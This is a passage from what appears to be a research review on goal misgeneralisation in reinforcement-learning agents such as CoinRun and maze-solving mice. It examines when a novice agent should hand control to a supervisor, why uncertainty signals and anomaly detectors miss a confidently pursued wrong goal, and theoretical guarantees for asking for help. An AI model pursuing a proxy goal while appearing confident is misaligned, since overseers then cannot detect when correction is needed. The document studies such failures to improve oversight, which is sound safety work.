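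The ask-for-help percentage hides this difference because it weights every step equally. Long failed episodes contribute many more steps than short successful ones, so if a signal is active at the wall, most of the requests it triggers can come in levels the novice has already got wrong.

### A second experiment with a lasting handover

*Getting by Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From an Expert*, a follow-up by Czempin and colleagues (2026), changed the rule so that when the novice asks for help, the supervisor takes over and stays in control until the episode ends. Plaut, who worked on both studies and summarises this one in his research agenda, justifies the rule by arguing that in high-stakes applications, which interest him most, a supervisor should take over whenever there is substantial uncertainty, though handing control back might sometimes be practical.

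The follow-up also used a different random comparison, which is easy to confuse with the earlier one. Here the novice decides at the start of each level, with probability p, whether to hand the whole level to the supervisor. The expected return is then

(1 − p) × (novice's return) + p × (supervisor's return),

a straight line from one agent's score to the other's. A signal above the line is picking out levels where the supervisor is particularly needed. A signal on the line might as well be tossing a coin before each level.

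Two simple methods, maximum probability and random asking, did best. Random asking, which Plaut calls the heuristic, requests help with a fixed probability q at every step, as in the random comparison of 2024. The more sophisticated methods, Deep SVDD and an ensemble, did not beat random requests at the start of the level. Deep SVDD was tested on images and on internal features. The ensemble was a group of networks whose disagreement served as the uncertainty signal.

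The possible gains were modest. Plaut plots the average returns, including those of the novice and the supervisor playing alone, on a scale labelled from 8.2 to 9.6, so the methods differed by at most about 1.4 points. Plaut describes their success as moderate at best. If the coin was still worth 10, even the novice without help must have collected it in roughly four levels out of five. The novice ignores the coin but can hit it by accident, because the coin often lies on or near the route to the right.

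### Why random requests at every step work

An agent that asks with probability q at each step gets through t steps without asking with probability (1 − q)ᵗ. The chance that it has asked by step t is therefore

1 − (1 − q)ᵗ.

This rises with time, so the novice is much more likely to ask in a long episode than in a short one:

| Chance of asking per step, q | By step 35 | By step 100 | By step 1,000 |
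|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 3% | 10% | 63% |
| 0.005 | 16% | 39% | 99% |
| 0.02 | 51% | 87% | nearly 100% |

In CoinRun, a long episode is a good sign that the novice has failed. Reaching the coin ends the level, so successful episodes tend to be short, while a novice that misses the coin and reaches the wall stays there until time runs out. The method therefore brings in the supervisor mostly where the novice has failed, even though it doesn't refer to coins, walls or confidence.

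An invented example illustrates the size of the effect. Suppose the novice gets the coin by step 35 in 80 of 100 levels and is stuck at the wall for 1,000 steps in the other 20, and the supervisor always gets the coin once it takes over. With q = 0.005, the novice asks for help in about 13 of the 80 easy levels and nearly all of the 20 it would fail. The two together get close to 100 coins with about 33 handovers. If the novice instead handed over at the start of 33 randomly chosen levels, only 6 or 7 would be levels it was going to fail, and the total would be about 87 coins.

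The right value of q depends on how long normal episodes last. If q were 0.02, the novice would ask for help in half of the levels it was about to finish correctly. If q were 0.001, it would still not have asked for help in more than a third of the failed levels after 1,000 steps. In the invented example, a simple timer that called the supervisor at step 100 would do better than any of these values of q, with 20 handovers and 100 coins. Plaut describes the heuristic similarly, saying that an agent that has worked on a task for a while without solving it should probably ask for help.

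In the real game, an agent that runs into a monster fails early, usually before a method that relies on elapsed time would call for help. The supervisor also needs enough time to walk back to the coin. The larger limitation, as Plaut says, is that the heuristic works only because going to the wrong place does no harm in CoinRun. It calls for help only after the novice has finished pursuing the proxy goal.

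### Did the handover rule rescue maximum probability?

Maximum probability did much worse than random requests at every step in 2024, but the two were the best methods in the follow-up. The new handover rule is a plausible reason, though this is an inference from the two designs and is not in Plaut's summary.

If the novice's confidence still falls mainly at the right wall, it still asks for help only after making the mistake. Under the old rule, a request moved it one step to the left. Under the new rule, a request covers the entire walk back, so the level can still end at the coin. The delay no longer matters much if the novice is alive and has time left. Requests at the wall also now have the advantage of selecting levels that the novice has failed. Maximum probability would then work like the heuristic, except that reaching the wall would trigger the request instead of elapsed time.

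The rule might also explain why Deep SVDD did worse. Its scores may depend largely on scenery, such as the background pattern and the colours of the ground, which stays much the same throughout a level. If so, a level with unusual scenery would trigger a request almost at once, and one with ordinary scenery might never trigger one, even if the novice spent hundreds of steps at the wall. When the first request determines who plays the rest of the level, such a detector is in effect choosing levels at random from the start, which is the baseline it failed to beat. Under the old rule, its requests were spread along the level and some brought help in time.

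Some evidence suggests that the lasting handover rule does not explain the whole improvement. If it did, maximum logit should have improved as much as maximum probability, since the two were indistinguishable in 2024. But maximum logit was not one of the two best methods in the follow-up. The experiments may also have differed in other ways, such as how the novice was trained. Running the same novice with the same thresholds under both rules would show how much the rule contributed.

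Another benchmark shows that signals of this kind can beat Deep SVDD without a lasting handover. *Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh and colleagues, 2025) compared 23 ways of deciding when to ask for help in 19 environments: 3 gridworlds, 11 video games including CoinRun, and 5 simulated robot-arm tasks. As in the 2024 study, the decision was made afresh at every step, so control could pass back and forth. Signals based on the logits did significantly better than Deep SVDD in 10 of the 19 environments. Deep SVDD ran with its default settings, so tuning might have narrowed the gap.

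The benchmark doesn't test goal misgeneralisation, however. Its version of CoinRun moves the novice from easy levels to hard ones but keeps the coin by the wall. The novice mainly lacks skill, and an agent that lacks skill may well be unsure of its next move. In one of the gridworlds, the agent has to find a key, unlock a door and reach a goal, first on a 5-by-5 grid and then on an 8-by-8 grid. Asking for help when the maximum logit was low did as well as the best helper the researchers could train on the test levels. The novice had the right goal and needed help with a longer version of a familiar task. An uncertainty signal can detect that need more easily than it can detect a novice heading confidently for the wrong place.

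Even so, asking at random, with a fixed probability at each step, beat more sophisticated methods in several of the environments, and no method came first in more than 3 of the 19. Random requests can therefore do well on tasks other than the 2024 study's moved coin. Anyone who proposes a new signal needs to compare it with random requests at the same frequency and, for tasks that end on success, with a timer too.

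Danesh and colleagues also studied how to choose a threshold before deployment, a question the curves from 2024 leave open. Each time the supervisor acted, they subtracted a fraction α of the supervisor's average reward per step. At α = 1, an agent that always asks gets a total reward of about zero. They then simulated the test using only the training levels, with a deliberately undertrained agent as the novice and the real novice as the supervisor, and kept the threshold that scored best. In most environments, this worked nearly as well as choosing with full knowledge of the test, but CoinRun was one of two notable exceptions. A designer there would have got less from these methods than a curve over all possible thresholds suggests.

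### What the novice kept from the help

The novice in the 2024 study did not learn from the supervisor's moves. The lasting handover in the follow-up gives the novice much more it could learn from, because each request produces a demonstration of how to get from its current position to the coin, but the follow-up did not train on these demonstrations either. Plaut states that neither study lets the agent learn between episodes, and he lists learning from the supervisor's demonstrations as a future project.

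Both experiments therefore measured only correction, and the novice's need for help could not decline. In the invented example above, the supervisor takes over 33 of the first 100 levels and would still take over about 33 of the last 100 in a run of 10,000.

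## Why do uncertainty signals miss a wrong goal?

In CoinRun, asking for help at random did at least as well as asking when the novice seemed unsure. Some moments are much better for asking than others, but the uncertainty signals don't identify them. Trinh and colleagues showed that these moments exist by training two more rules for asking, this time on the test levels themselves, with the coin in random places. Both rules did far better than random asking.

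### Rules trained on the test levels

Trinh and colleagues call these two rules skylines. The *Skyline* page of Duo-AI's software documentation defines the term as an estimate of the best possible performance. Each skyline only chooses between the novice's move and the supervisor's. Trinh and colleagues trained both skylines with PPO, as they did the novice and the supervisor. Designers could not rely on such a rule in practice, because it must be trained in the conditions that the agent is supposed to be unprepared for. People may also misjudge when an agent needs help. According to Duo-AI, agents may not perceive the world as people do, so a situation that looks easy to a person may be hard for the agent.

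One of the two skylines received the image of the game screen as input. The other received the novice's features from the second-to-last layer, as one version of Deep SVDD had. The table shows how often each skyline asked for help, on average, with and without the coin in view.

| Input to the skyline | Coin in view | No coin in view |
|---|---|---|
| Screen image | 11.4% | 0% |
| Novice's internal features | 6.1% | 13.4% |

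The skyline that received the screen image asked for help only when there was a coin. It still left the novice in control most of the time, presumably because a few well-timed moves are enough to land on the coin.

The skyline with the novice's features asked for help more than twice as often when there was no coin. Trinh and colleagues watched its runs and found that it tended to ask near ledges, where the agent has to decide whether to jump and how far. Many of the coins in its training levels lay on ledges, so asking for help there is a good strategy for a rule that can't detect coins.

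Trinh and colleagues infer from this that the novice's internal state does not represent the coin at all. If they are right, any signal computed from that state will miss a misplaced coin. They blame the training algorithm, which they think fails to capture things not immediately relevant to reward. The coin was the source of the reward, but in training it always stood beside the end wall, so a network could earn the reward by recognising the wall, or just by moving right, without representing the coin separately.

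### Does the evidence show that the coin is missing?

The skyline's behaviour shows that it did not rely on the coin, but the features may still contain some trace of it. PPO often settles on a strategy that works well enough, and asking for help near ledges worked very well, so a faint or awkwardly encoded trace could have gone unused.

The request rates are also hard to interpret. If ledges were a proxy for coins, there should have been more requests with a coin in view, but there were fewer. The skyline may have been asking the supervisor for help with difficult jumps in general. Both skylines outscored the supervisor playing alone, so they must have combined the two players' strengths as well as corrected a wrong goal. Or the features may contain something that correlates with the coin, such as how far the agent has gone. Averages over whole runs cannot distinguish these explanations.

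A probe would be a more direct test. Researchers would take many pairs of screens identical except for the coin, run them through the novice's network, and train a simple classifier to tell from the features which screens have the coin. If the classifier did no better than guessing on new pairs, that would be good evidence that the layer does not encode the coin in any easily readable form. Trinh and colleagues do not report such a test. They also looked only at the second-to-last layer, and a network can detect an object in an earlier layer and discard that information before that point.

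Even if the coin is missing from the novice's features, that cannot fully explain why the signals failed. The skyline that asked for help near ledges had the same input as Deep SVDD and apparently did not detect coins either, yet it far outscored both Deep SVDD and random asking. The features therefore contained enough information to time requests well. Deep SVDD could not learn which parts of that information mattered because it was trained only on what normal training scenes look like, while the skyline was trained on reward from the test levels.

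### A maze network that tracks the cheese

*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) shows that a network can represent the intended goal and still pursue another one. It examines one of the mouse agents that Langosco and colleagues trained to find cheese in a maze. During training, the cheese was always in the top right 5-by-5 region. When the cheese was elsewhere, the mouse sometimes went to it and sometimes went towards the top right corner.

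Mini and colleagues focused on about 5,000 mazes in which the routes to the cheese and to the corner split at a fork. The mouse reached the cheese in 71.4% of them. Three distances, including the straight-line distance from the fork to the cheese, were enough to predict the outcome with 82.4% accuracy. Straight-line distance mattered even after the researchers accounted for the number of steps to the cheese, which suggests that cheese attracts the mouse more when it is visually close.

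They then looked at the network's activity about halfway through its layers. This activity consists of 128 channels, each a 16-by-16 grid of numbers laid out roughly like the maze. In 11 of these channels, the high numbers moved with the cheese.

To check that the channels mattered, Mini and colleagues replaced their activations with those recorded in a different maze. This changed the mouse's most probable move at the fork in 40% of 200 cases when the cheese was in a different place in the second maze, but in only 11% when it was in the same place. The channels therefore influence the mouse mainly through the position of the cheese, although other features of the maze have some effect.

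Changing just one of 32,768 numbers was often enough to send the mouse to a chosen part of the maze. Moving the real cheese worked better than editing all 11 channels, so the network must also track the cheese in other ways. The mouse sometimes ignored an edited location, just as it sometimes ignored real cheese. For example, when the replacement channels placed the cheese far from the top right corner, the mouse behaved as if there were no cheese.

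This does not contradict what Trinh and colleagues concluded about CoinRun, because the two agents had different training. The mouse had to find the cheese within the 5-by-5 region to finish a level, while the CoinRun novice never had to locate the coin separately from the end of the level. A little variation in the coin's position can make a large difference. When Shah and colleagues spread the coins evenly over the rightmost 20% of the level in training, the agent learned to reach coins anywhere.

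Langosco and colleagues also trained a mouse whose cheese was always in exactly the same square, which is a closer comparison. If that mouse's network also had channels that tracked the cheese, the inference about CoinRun would look much weaker.

### A coin detector in CoinRun

An earlier study of CoinRun itself, in which the coin was always at the end of the level, is more troubling for the inference. In *Understanding RL Vision*, Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) trained a network for about 2 billion time steps and searched its layers for features that people could recognise. In the third of its five convolutional layers, which process the image, they found features that responded to buzzsaws, enemies and coins.

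The coin feature also affected the network's estimate of its chance of success. Once, a curved yellow-brown shape in the background appeared next to a wall. The network misclassified it as a coin, and its estimate rose from 95% to 98% for one time step.

Training with a fixed coin does not prevent a network from developing a coin detector. This conflicts with the claim that agents trained this way have no representation of the coin, though the information could still be lost by the second-to-last layer. Hilton and colleagues found the third layer much easier to interpret than the others, and describe later features as hard-to-decipher mixtures of objects. Their network also differed from the usual design, with fewer convolutional layers, so the novice in the 2024 experiment may not have had the same feature.

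The feature also may not detect coins in general. Every training level ended with both a coin and a long wall, so training did not determine how much each should add to the network's estimate. Hilton and colleagues give an example in which the estimate should rise by 2 percentage points when the end of the level appears. The network could add 1 point for the coin and 1 for the wall, or 3 for the coin and −1 for the wall, with much the same result. A feature that worked perfectly in training could therefore behave quite differently when a coin appeared without a wall.

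That seems to have happened when the group that created the moved-coin levels ran this published network on them. The network ran past coins, just as the group's own agent did, and the coin generally stopped contributing to the estimate of success. But those levels came from a slightly different version of the game, so the change in graphics may have contributed.

Other measurements also suggest a weak response to the coin. When Langosco and colleagues mapped which parts of the screen most influenced their critic at the end of a level, the wall stood out at least as much as the coin. The 2023 paper *CoinRun* reports that a standard agent got the displaced coin in 59.13% of levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. The paper suggests that the difference could be due to the standard agent's greater skill at avoiding monsters, lava and dead ends, in which case attraction to the coin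 isn't needed to explain it.

It is hard to show that a network has no representation of an object, because the network may detect the object in several ways. When Hilton and colleagues edited their network to remove the buzzsaw feature they had found, the share of levels lost to buzzsaws rose from 0.37% to 12.76%. When they instead made the buzzsaws invisible to the original network, the share was 32.20%, so the edited network was clearly still detecting some buzzsaws by other means. A search that found no coin feature in the novice could also have missed one.

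It is quite possible that the novice's early layers respond to the coin but that the coin hardly affects its choice of move. The next question is which signals could detect this response.

### Why confidence stays high at the coin

All the signals based on the choice of move are calculated from the novice's final outputs. Imagine two screens that are identical except that one, s₁, has a coin in the middle of the level and the other, s₀, does not. If the novice ignores the coin completely, it gives every move the same probability on both screens:

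π(a | s₁) = π(a | s₀) for every move a.

Any signal g that depends only on these probabilities must then have the same value on both screens:

g(π(· | s₁)) = g(π(· | s₀)).

The choice of g doesn't matter, whether it is the maximum probability, the entropy or something more elaborate. Neither does the threshold, because any threshold that triggers a request at the coin also triggers one at the same spot without the coin. Signals based on logits fail for the same reason if the logits are the same on both screens.

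The more completely an agent has learned to ignore the intended goal, the less its confidence can change when that goal comes into view. This is a problem for the approach of asking for help when confidence is low. Suppose an agent is still slightly drawn to the coin, and jumps with probability 0.98 when there is no coin and 0.93 when there is one. Its confidence falls at the coin, but if ordinary difficult jumps often lower it to 0.6, a threshold low enough to avoid requests on most of those jumps will never trigger one at the coin.

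Uncertainty signals might work better for an agent with two competing goals. If cheese to the left and a corner to the right attracted the mouse equally, it might give each turn a probability of 0.5, and the high entropy would show where it needed help. Mini and colleagues did not test entropy as a trigger for asking. Their results suggest it would work only some of the time, because a few distances largely determine which way the mouse goes. The mouse may give one move a high probability in most mazes, including those where it walks away from the cheese.

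### Looking further back in the network

A detector that reads an earlier layer, or the screen image, can avoid this problem. An ordinary network of this kind calculates each layer from the one before, so once a layer has lost all information about the coin, later layers cannot recover it. A detector closer to the image is therefore more likely to receive information about the coin, but it also has to handle more details unrelated to the goal, such as backgrounds, ground colours and monsters.

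A crude calculation shows how variation in scenery can keep an anomaly score from detecting a misplaced coin. These networks receive an image of 64 by 64 pixels, or 4,096 in total. Suppose the score adds up how unusual each pixel is, with an average of 1 point per pixel. Suppose also that differences in scenery make the total vary between screens in a bell-shaped distribution, with a standard deviation of about 10%, or 410 points. If a misplaced coin covers 16 pixels and makes each of them ten times as unusual as average, it raises the total by 144 points, about a third of a standard deviation. A threshold that flags 20% of ordinary screens would then flag about 31% of screens with a misplaced coin, missing more than two thirds of them.

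Deep SVDD has a similar difficulty, even though it does not simply add up pixels, because nothing in its training indicates that a few yellow pixels matter more than an unusual sky. Trinh and colleagues suspected this when their image-based detector did poorly. The skyline with the screen image supports their suspicion, because it learned from reward to find the coin in the same kind of image.

Each way of building a detector has a drawback. A detector that uses the novice's outputs avoids most of the irrelevant scenery, but those outputs may not reflect the coin at all. The image does contain the coin, but nothing trains an unsupervised detector to single it out. Training the detector on situations that distinguish the intended goal from the learned one solves the problem, but a designer who had those situations could use them to train the agent itself.

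### The same comparison in 19 environments

CoinRun with a moved coin is a single case and may not be typical. *YRC-Bench* (Danesh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025), the published version of the benchmark study in which random asking did so well, addresses a more general problem called YRC-0, short for yielding and requesting control. In YRC-0, an agent has to learn when to hand over control to an expert in new environments, without interacting with the expert during training.

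The preprint sets this up with a novice policy πₙ, an expert policy πₑ and a coordination policy μ, which decides who acts. At each step, μ looks at the situation s and puts out either n or e:

- if μ(s) = n, the next action comes from πₙ;
- if μ(s) = e, the next action comes from πₑ.

The environment responds to an action in the same way whether the novice or the expert chose it. The researchers can use the novice and the training environments to build μ, but not the expert or the test environments. Apart from the final evaluation, they used the expert and the test environments only for comparison, to train skylines and to choose thresholds with full knowledge of the test.

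The methods in the preprint include asking for help always, never or at random, using thresholds on five scores computed from the novice's logits to decide when to ask, and Deep SVDD. The 2024 CoinRun experiment did not include two of these scores, the gap between the two highest probabilities and energy, which combines all the logits into one number. For Deep SVDD and the skylines, the researchers tried the screen image, the novice's features and its action probabilities as inputs, separately and in combination.

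No method won consistently. To find out why, the preprint splits each method into a part that proposes candidate rules, such as a set of possible thresholds, and a part that chooses between them. Choosing with full knowledge of the test hardly helped in most environments, but replacing the candidates with skylines improved scores substantially in 10 of the 19. The main weakness was therefore the candidate rules. If no threshold on a single number works well, choosing a different threshold doesn't help much.

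A robot-arm task, packing pairs of objects into boxes, is a particularly clear example. The best ordinary methods, all based on the novice's logits, scored 0.73. The weakest skyline scored 0.83 using only the novice's action probabilities, which come from the same logits. The novice's outputs evidently contained useful information that was lost when the ordinary methods reduced them to one summary number and applied a threshold. However, the skyline had the large advantage of training on the test tasks, and an unsupervised method would still need a way to find the same pattern.

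The preprint also supports part of Trinh and colleagues' conclusion about internal features. In 15 of the 19 environments, skylines did better when their input included the raw observation than when they had only the novice's features or outputs. The advantage was clearer in the video games and robot-arm tasks than in the gridworlds, where the observations are already simple. The researchers suggest that a novice trained only to perform tasks alone does not learn helpful information about its own uncertainty in a form that is easy to extract.

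That may be true, but the comparison is somewhat uneven. A skyline that receives images trains its own visual network on the test tasks, while one that receives only the novice's features is limited to the output of an already trained network. Some of the difference could therefore come from the extra training rather than from anything missing in the novice. Retraining a copy of the novice's visual layers as part of the skyline would help separate these explanations.

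The benchmark is less informative about wrong goals because its shifts mostly change difficulty or appearance. For example, the robot arm has to handle objects with new shapes and colours, and the coin in CoinRun stays by the wall.

Signals based on confidence can work very well under such shifts. In the climbing game, logit-based methods showed no statistically significant difference from the skylines. In a gridworld with a gap in a strip of lava, a method based on the difference between the top two probabilities came close to the best skyline. According to the preprint, this was because the novice was confident on safe ground and much less confident near the lava. The novice had learned to treat a fatal drop differently because it had already mattered in training, whereas the coin in the middle of a CoinRun level had never required a different move.

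The choice of environments may also favour uncertainty signals. The researchers left out environments where they could not build a simulated test, which required an undertrained novice that did about as well on the training levels as the real novice did on the test levels. This substitution makes sense when the test levels are simply harder. It models a moved coin poorly, because an undertrained novice plays worse but still finds the coin next to the wall.

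### Four ways for a signal to fail

An agent can fail to ask for help for several reasons, which are hard to tell apart from the score alone. For each reason, the table gives a test in CoinRun and the kind of signal that might still work.

| Why the signal misses the coin | How to test for it | What might still work |
|---|---|---|
| The network does not represent the coin | Probes fail to detect the coin in any layer | A detector that uses the screen image |
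| The network represents the coin, but the policy does not use it | A probe succeeds, but removing the coin from the screen leaves the choice of move unchanged | A detector that uses the layer where the coin is represented |
| The coin is too small to look anomalous | The anomaly score rises if the coin is made larger | A detector that looks for unfamiliar arrangements of objects |
| The policy responds to the coin but is confident in the proxy | The probabilities change with the coin, but one move that serves the proxy stays far ahead | A signal that does not depend on the novice's confidence |

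The same agent can have more than one of these problems. Trinh and colleagues favour a missing representation to explain CoinRun, and their image-based detector probably did badly because the coin is small. The older CoinRun network has a coin feature, which suggests that it represents the coin but its policy doesn't use that representation. The maze mouse comes closest to being confident in the proxy, because it tracks the cheese and sometimes acts on it, but still goes to the corner when the cheese is far enough away.

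Different causes call for different remedies. Trinh and colleagues recommend giving agents better internal representations of their environment so they can detect anomalies earlier. This could help an anomaly detector that uses those representations, but the novice would not become less confident unless its choice of move also came to depend on the coin. For example, the mouse already has 11 channels that track the cheese, but it still walks past the cheese.

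## Can the agent learn the right goal from the answers it gets?

Neither CoinRun study let the novice learn from the supervisor's moves. Suppose that a training program now uses each answer to update the novice's policy. Four conditions have to hold before this amounts to repair:

- The agent asks in a distinguishing situation.
- The answer separates the goals, meaning that the intended goal calls for it and the proxy goal does not.
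- Training on the answer changes the policy.
- The change carries over to new situations in which the agent has no help.

An answer can fail to separate the goals even on a level that distinguishes them. Put the coin halfway along a level and let the novice ask near the start. The supervisor replies "step right", because the coin is to the right, but so is the wall. For a learner that keeps track of both goals, Bayes' rule gives

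P(coin | answer) / P(wall | answer) = [P(answer | coin) / P(answer | wall)] × [P(coin) / P(wall)].

Suppose the learner initially gives each goal a probability of 0.5 and the supervisor makes the best move 90% of the time. "Step right" has a probability of 0.9 under both goals, so a hundred such answers leave the learner at 0.5. Once the novice has passed the coin, the supervisor replies "step left", which has a probability of 0.9 if the goal is the coin and at most 0.1 if it is the wall. One such answer raises the probability of the coin to at least 0.9, and a second to about 0.99.

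An ordinary network doesn't keep such probabilities, but the effect is similar. The usual training loss for copying a move is −ln p, where p is the probability the novice gave it. If the novice steps right with probability 0.98, the loss for "step right" is 0.02, so the network barely changes. If the novice gives "step left" a probability of 0.01, the loss for that answer is 4.6.

Late requests are therefore more useful for repair than for correction. In the 2024 study, the novice mostly asked at the right-hand wall, where the supervisor's answer contradicts the proxy. The novice might still learn something narrower than the intended goal, such as "turn back at the wall if the level hasn't ended". It would then collect many coins on the way back, so a tester would need to check whether it takes the coin on the first pass.

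The third condition depends on which parts of the network the training changes. If Trinh and colleagues are right that the novice's internal state leaves out the coin, retraining only the last layer cannot work, because that layer gets no information about the coin. Training would have to change the earlier layers, where that information is still present.

Evidence on the fourth condition is mixed. Shah and colleagues trained agents with coins in the last fifth of the level, and these agents learned to reach coins anywhere. But the coin positions varied from the start of training, so the agents did not first have to unlearn a proxy. Brown and Young trained maze agents on two objects in succession, for 3 million steps each. Afterwards, the agents still valued features of the first object, even features that the second lacked. When the two objects shared a feature, the agents valued it more,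 and they valued the second object's other feature much less than they otherwise would have. By analogy, if most corrections lead a novice to the right, it might strengthen its habit of moving right and learn little about coins.

### Learning when some mistakes are final

Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, prove that an agent can learn from requested help even where a single mistake may be irreparable. Most learning algorithms with proven guarantees more or less try everything and see what works. A sequel, *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025), shows why this can fail with an example called "Heaven or Hell". An agent has two actions. One leads permanently to a place where every later step gives a reward of 1, and the other leads permanently to a place where every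 later step gives 0. Without help, the agent can find out which is which only by trying one, but a supervisor who knows can tell it in a single answer.

In the first paper's model, the agent sees a situation at each step and either acts or asks. If it asks, it takes the supervisor's action. The payoff μ for each step is the chance of avoiding a catastrophe on that step, so the chance of avoiding one over all T steps is the product μ₁ × μ₂ × … × μ_T. An agent that is 99.9% safe at every step has about a 37% chance of lasting 1,000 steps. Regret is the supervisor's chance of avoiding a catastrophe over all T steps minus the agent's. Plaut and colleagues want both regret and the share of steps on which the agent asks to approach zero as T grows. The agent never observes the payoffs and learns only from the supervisor's answers.

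To learn anything about situations in which it has not asked, the agent needs some link between situations. Plaut and colleagues assume local generalisation: the supervisor's action in one situation is nearly as good in similar ones. If m(x) is the supervisor's action in situation x, then

|μ(x, m(x)) − μ(x, m(x′))| ≤ L × ‖x − x′‖,

where ‖x − x′‖ is the distance between the two situations and L is a constant. With L = 2 and a distance of 0.01, borrowing the answer from x′ adds at most 0.02 to the risk. Plaut gives the example of two spots on an X-ray, 3 mm and 3.1 mm wide, which probably carry a similar risk of cancer. If the risk jumped at 3 mm, a measure based only on size would violate the assumption, and a suitable measure would put the two spots far apart.

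Plaut and colleagues prove that under this assumption alone, any agent whose rate of asking falls to zero is, in the worst case, almost certain to cause a catastrophe. Their proof represents the possible situations as numbers from 0 to 1 and divides that range into many small sections. In each section, one of two actions is perfectly safe and the other is slightly risky, and the agent can't use an answer from one section to tell which action is safe in the next.

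For example, suppose a run has a million steps split into 10,000 sections, the agent makes 1,000 requests, and L = 1. At least 9,000 sections never get an answer, so the agent has to guess on about 900,000 steps and is wrong on about 450,000 of them. Each wrong guess adds a risk of only 0.000025 on average, but the chance of surviving them all is about 1 in 77,000. A supervisor who knows the safe actions would be certain to survive.

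The guarantee also assumes that the supervisor's policy belongs to a known class simple enough to learn. Learning theory has two standard measures of this simplicity. The VC dimension is the largest number of situations for which the class contains every possible pattern of two actions. If it is finite, the guarantee holds as long as the situations don't concentrate too heavily in a small region. The Littlestone dimension is a stricter measure, and if it is finite, the guarantee holds even when an adversary chooses every situation. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2025) point out that these are exactly the conditions that make ordinary online learning possible. With a supervisor and local generalisation, they are enough even when mistakes can be catastrophic.

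### How the algorithm decides when to ask

The algorithm gives each candidate policy a weight and asks the supervisor for help in two cases. At randomly chosen steps, it asks and lowers the weight of every policy that would have acted differently from the supervisor. At other steps, it draws a policy according to the weights and searches its stored answers for the most similar situation in which the supervisor took the action that policy proposes. If the distance between that situation and the current one exceeds a threshold ε, the agent asks, follows the answer and stores it.

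The proof bounds the number of mistakes and the harm from each. The weights ensure that the proposed action differs from the supervisor's on at most M steps. When the agent acts without asking, the supervisor has taken the same action in a stored situation within ε of the current one, so by local generalisation a mistake adds at most L × ε to the risk. Together, the mistakes add at most L × ε × M. An agent that will run for longer uses a smaller ε, and ε shrinks faster than M grows, so this total approaches zero.

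The proof must also show that the distance rule doesn't trigger too many requests. If the proposed action matches the answer, the new situation is more than ε from every stored situation with that action, and only a limited number of points that far apart fit into a limited space. If it doesn't match, the proposal was a mistake, and the number of mistakes is already limited.

These estimates use the settings in the sequel by Plaut and colleagues, assume that one number describes each situation, and leave out constants and logarithms. A run of 10,000 steps has about 10 mistakes. The threshold is 0.01, so the added risk is about 0.1. The agent makes about 1,000 random requests, and the distance rule adds roughly 100 more for each action.

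In CoinRun, this learning would count as repair. Suppose the class contains a policy that goes to the wall and one that goes to the coin, with equal weights. In the version worked out in the sequel, each wrong prediction multiplies a policy's weight by about 0.37. After five random requests at points where the two policies differ, the wall policy has less than 1% of the weight, and the agent would usually go for the coin even without help. If the human answered "step right" where both policies predicted it, their weights would not change.

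Only answers at the randomly chosen steps change the weights. When the agent asks because a situation is unfamiliar, the answer goes into the store, where it limits the harm from later mistakes. So although the theory supports asking in unfamiliar situations, the part of the algorithm that would replace a wrong policy relies on asking at random.

### From avoiding catastrophe to earning reward

The first paper covers only avoiding catastrophe. The sequel adds ordinary reward, in environments where the agent's actions determine which situations come next, some actions are irreversible, and nobody resets the agent. Regret is now how much less total reward the agent earns than the supervisor would have earned from the same starting point. In the Heaven or Hell example, an agent that takes the wrong path earns T − 1 less than the supervisor would have over T steps.

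Plaut and colleagues split this gap in two by considering the reward the supervisor would have earned at each step in the situations the agent actually reached. One part comes from the agent reaching worse situations than the supervisor would have, and the other from the agent taking worse actions in the situations it reached. If the bound on catastrophe is R, the first part is at most T × R, because a small chance of going astray can reduce the reward on every later step. The second is at most R, so the total is at most (T + 1) × R. Since R shrinks as T grows, regret grows more slowly than time. The number of requests also grows more slowly than time.

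Ignoring constants and logarithms, both bounds grow as T to the power (2n + 1)/(2n + 2), where n is the number of values needed to describe a situation. The table shows what this means for a run of a million steps.

| Values per situation, n | Growth of both bounds | Bound on requests, as a share of steps |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | T^0.75 | 3% |
| 2 | T^0.83 | 10% |
| 10 | T^0.95 | 53% |
| 100 | T^0.995 | 93% |
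| 4,096 | T^0.9999 | 99.8% |

The last row corresponds to a CoinRun screen with one value per pixel. These are upper bounds, so a real agent might ask much less, but for raw images the theorem guarantees almost no saving over constant supervision. Plaut and colleagues acknowledge that the bounds are barely better than linear when n is large. Their agent begins with no knowledge and has to cover the whole space with requests, so they suggest giving it existing data at the start.

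The theorem also assumes that the agent sees the full state of its environment and measures distances perfectly. It guarantees only that the agent will do nearly as well as the supervisor, who need not be optimal. If the supervisor always ran to the wall, an agent that learned from them would run to the wall too.

### Does the guarantee cover a proxy goal?

The agent in the theorem has no earlier training, so it has no proxy goal to unlearn. The guarantee would not cover the trained CoinRun novice even with the distance rule added, because the proof assumes an underlying learner whose mistakes become rarer. A novice with a fixed policy would keep disagreeing with the supervisor on about the same share of steps, so the bounds on both harm and requests for help would fail. For the guarantee to apply, the novice would have to be one candidate among several or keep learning in some other way.

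The guarantee also depends on how the agent measures similarity. The screens s₁ and s₀ differ only in the coin in the middle of s₁. The supervisor lands on the coin in s₁ and jumps onwards in s₀. If the measure includes the coin's position, the distance between the screens is above zero. Since ε shrinks as the planned run gets longer, even a small distance will exceed it if the run is long enough. The agent then can't apply the answer for s₀ to s₁, so it asks unless it has a closer example.

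Now suppose that the measure comes from features that leave out the coin. The distance is zero, and local generalisation requires

|μ(s₁, land) − μ(s₁, jump)| ≤ L × 0 = 0.

So either missing the coin makes no difference at all, or the assumption is false for every value of L. An agent that had stored the answer for s₀ would treat s₁ as familiar and could jump over the coin without asking.

Plaut and colleagues describe their algorithm as agnostic about how situations are represented, because a suitable representation must exist but the agent need not know which one it is. But the agent still has to compute distances in that representation, or have a detector that does. For a novice like the one in CoinRun, meeting this requirement is most of the problem. Plaut leaves open whether standard anomaly detectors in effect measure similarity in a suitable space. Deep SVDD's failure in CoinRun is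 some evidence that they may not.

The agent could still learn something if its distance measure didn't register the coin. The random requests don't depend on distance, and the limit on the number of mistakes doesn't require local generalisation. If the candidate policies take the screen as input, the answers to random requests would still move weight from the wall policy to the coin policy. But the agent would lose the limit on the harm from each mistake. That might be acceptable in CoinRun, where a mistake means a missed coin, but not for a surgical robot.

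### Asking in order to choose between candidates

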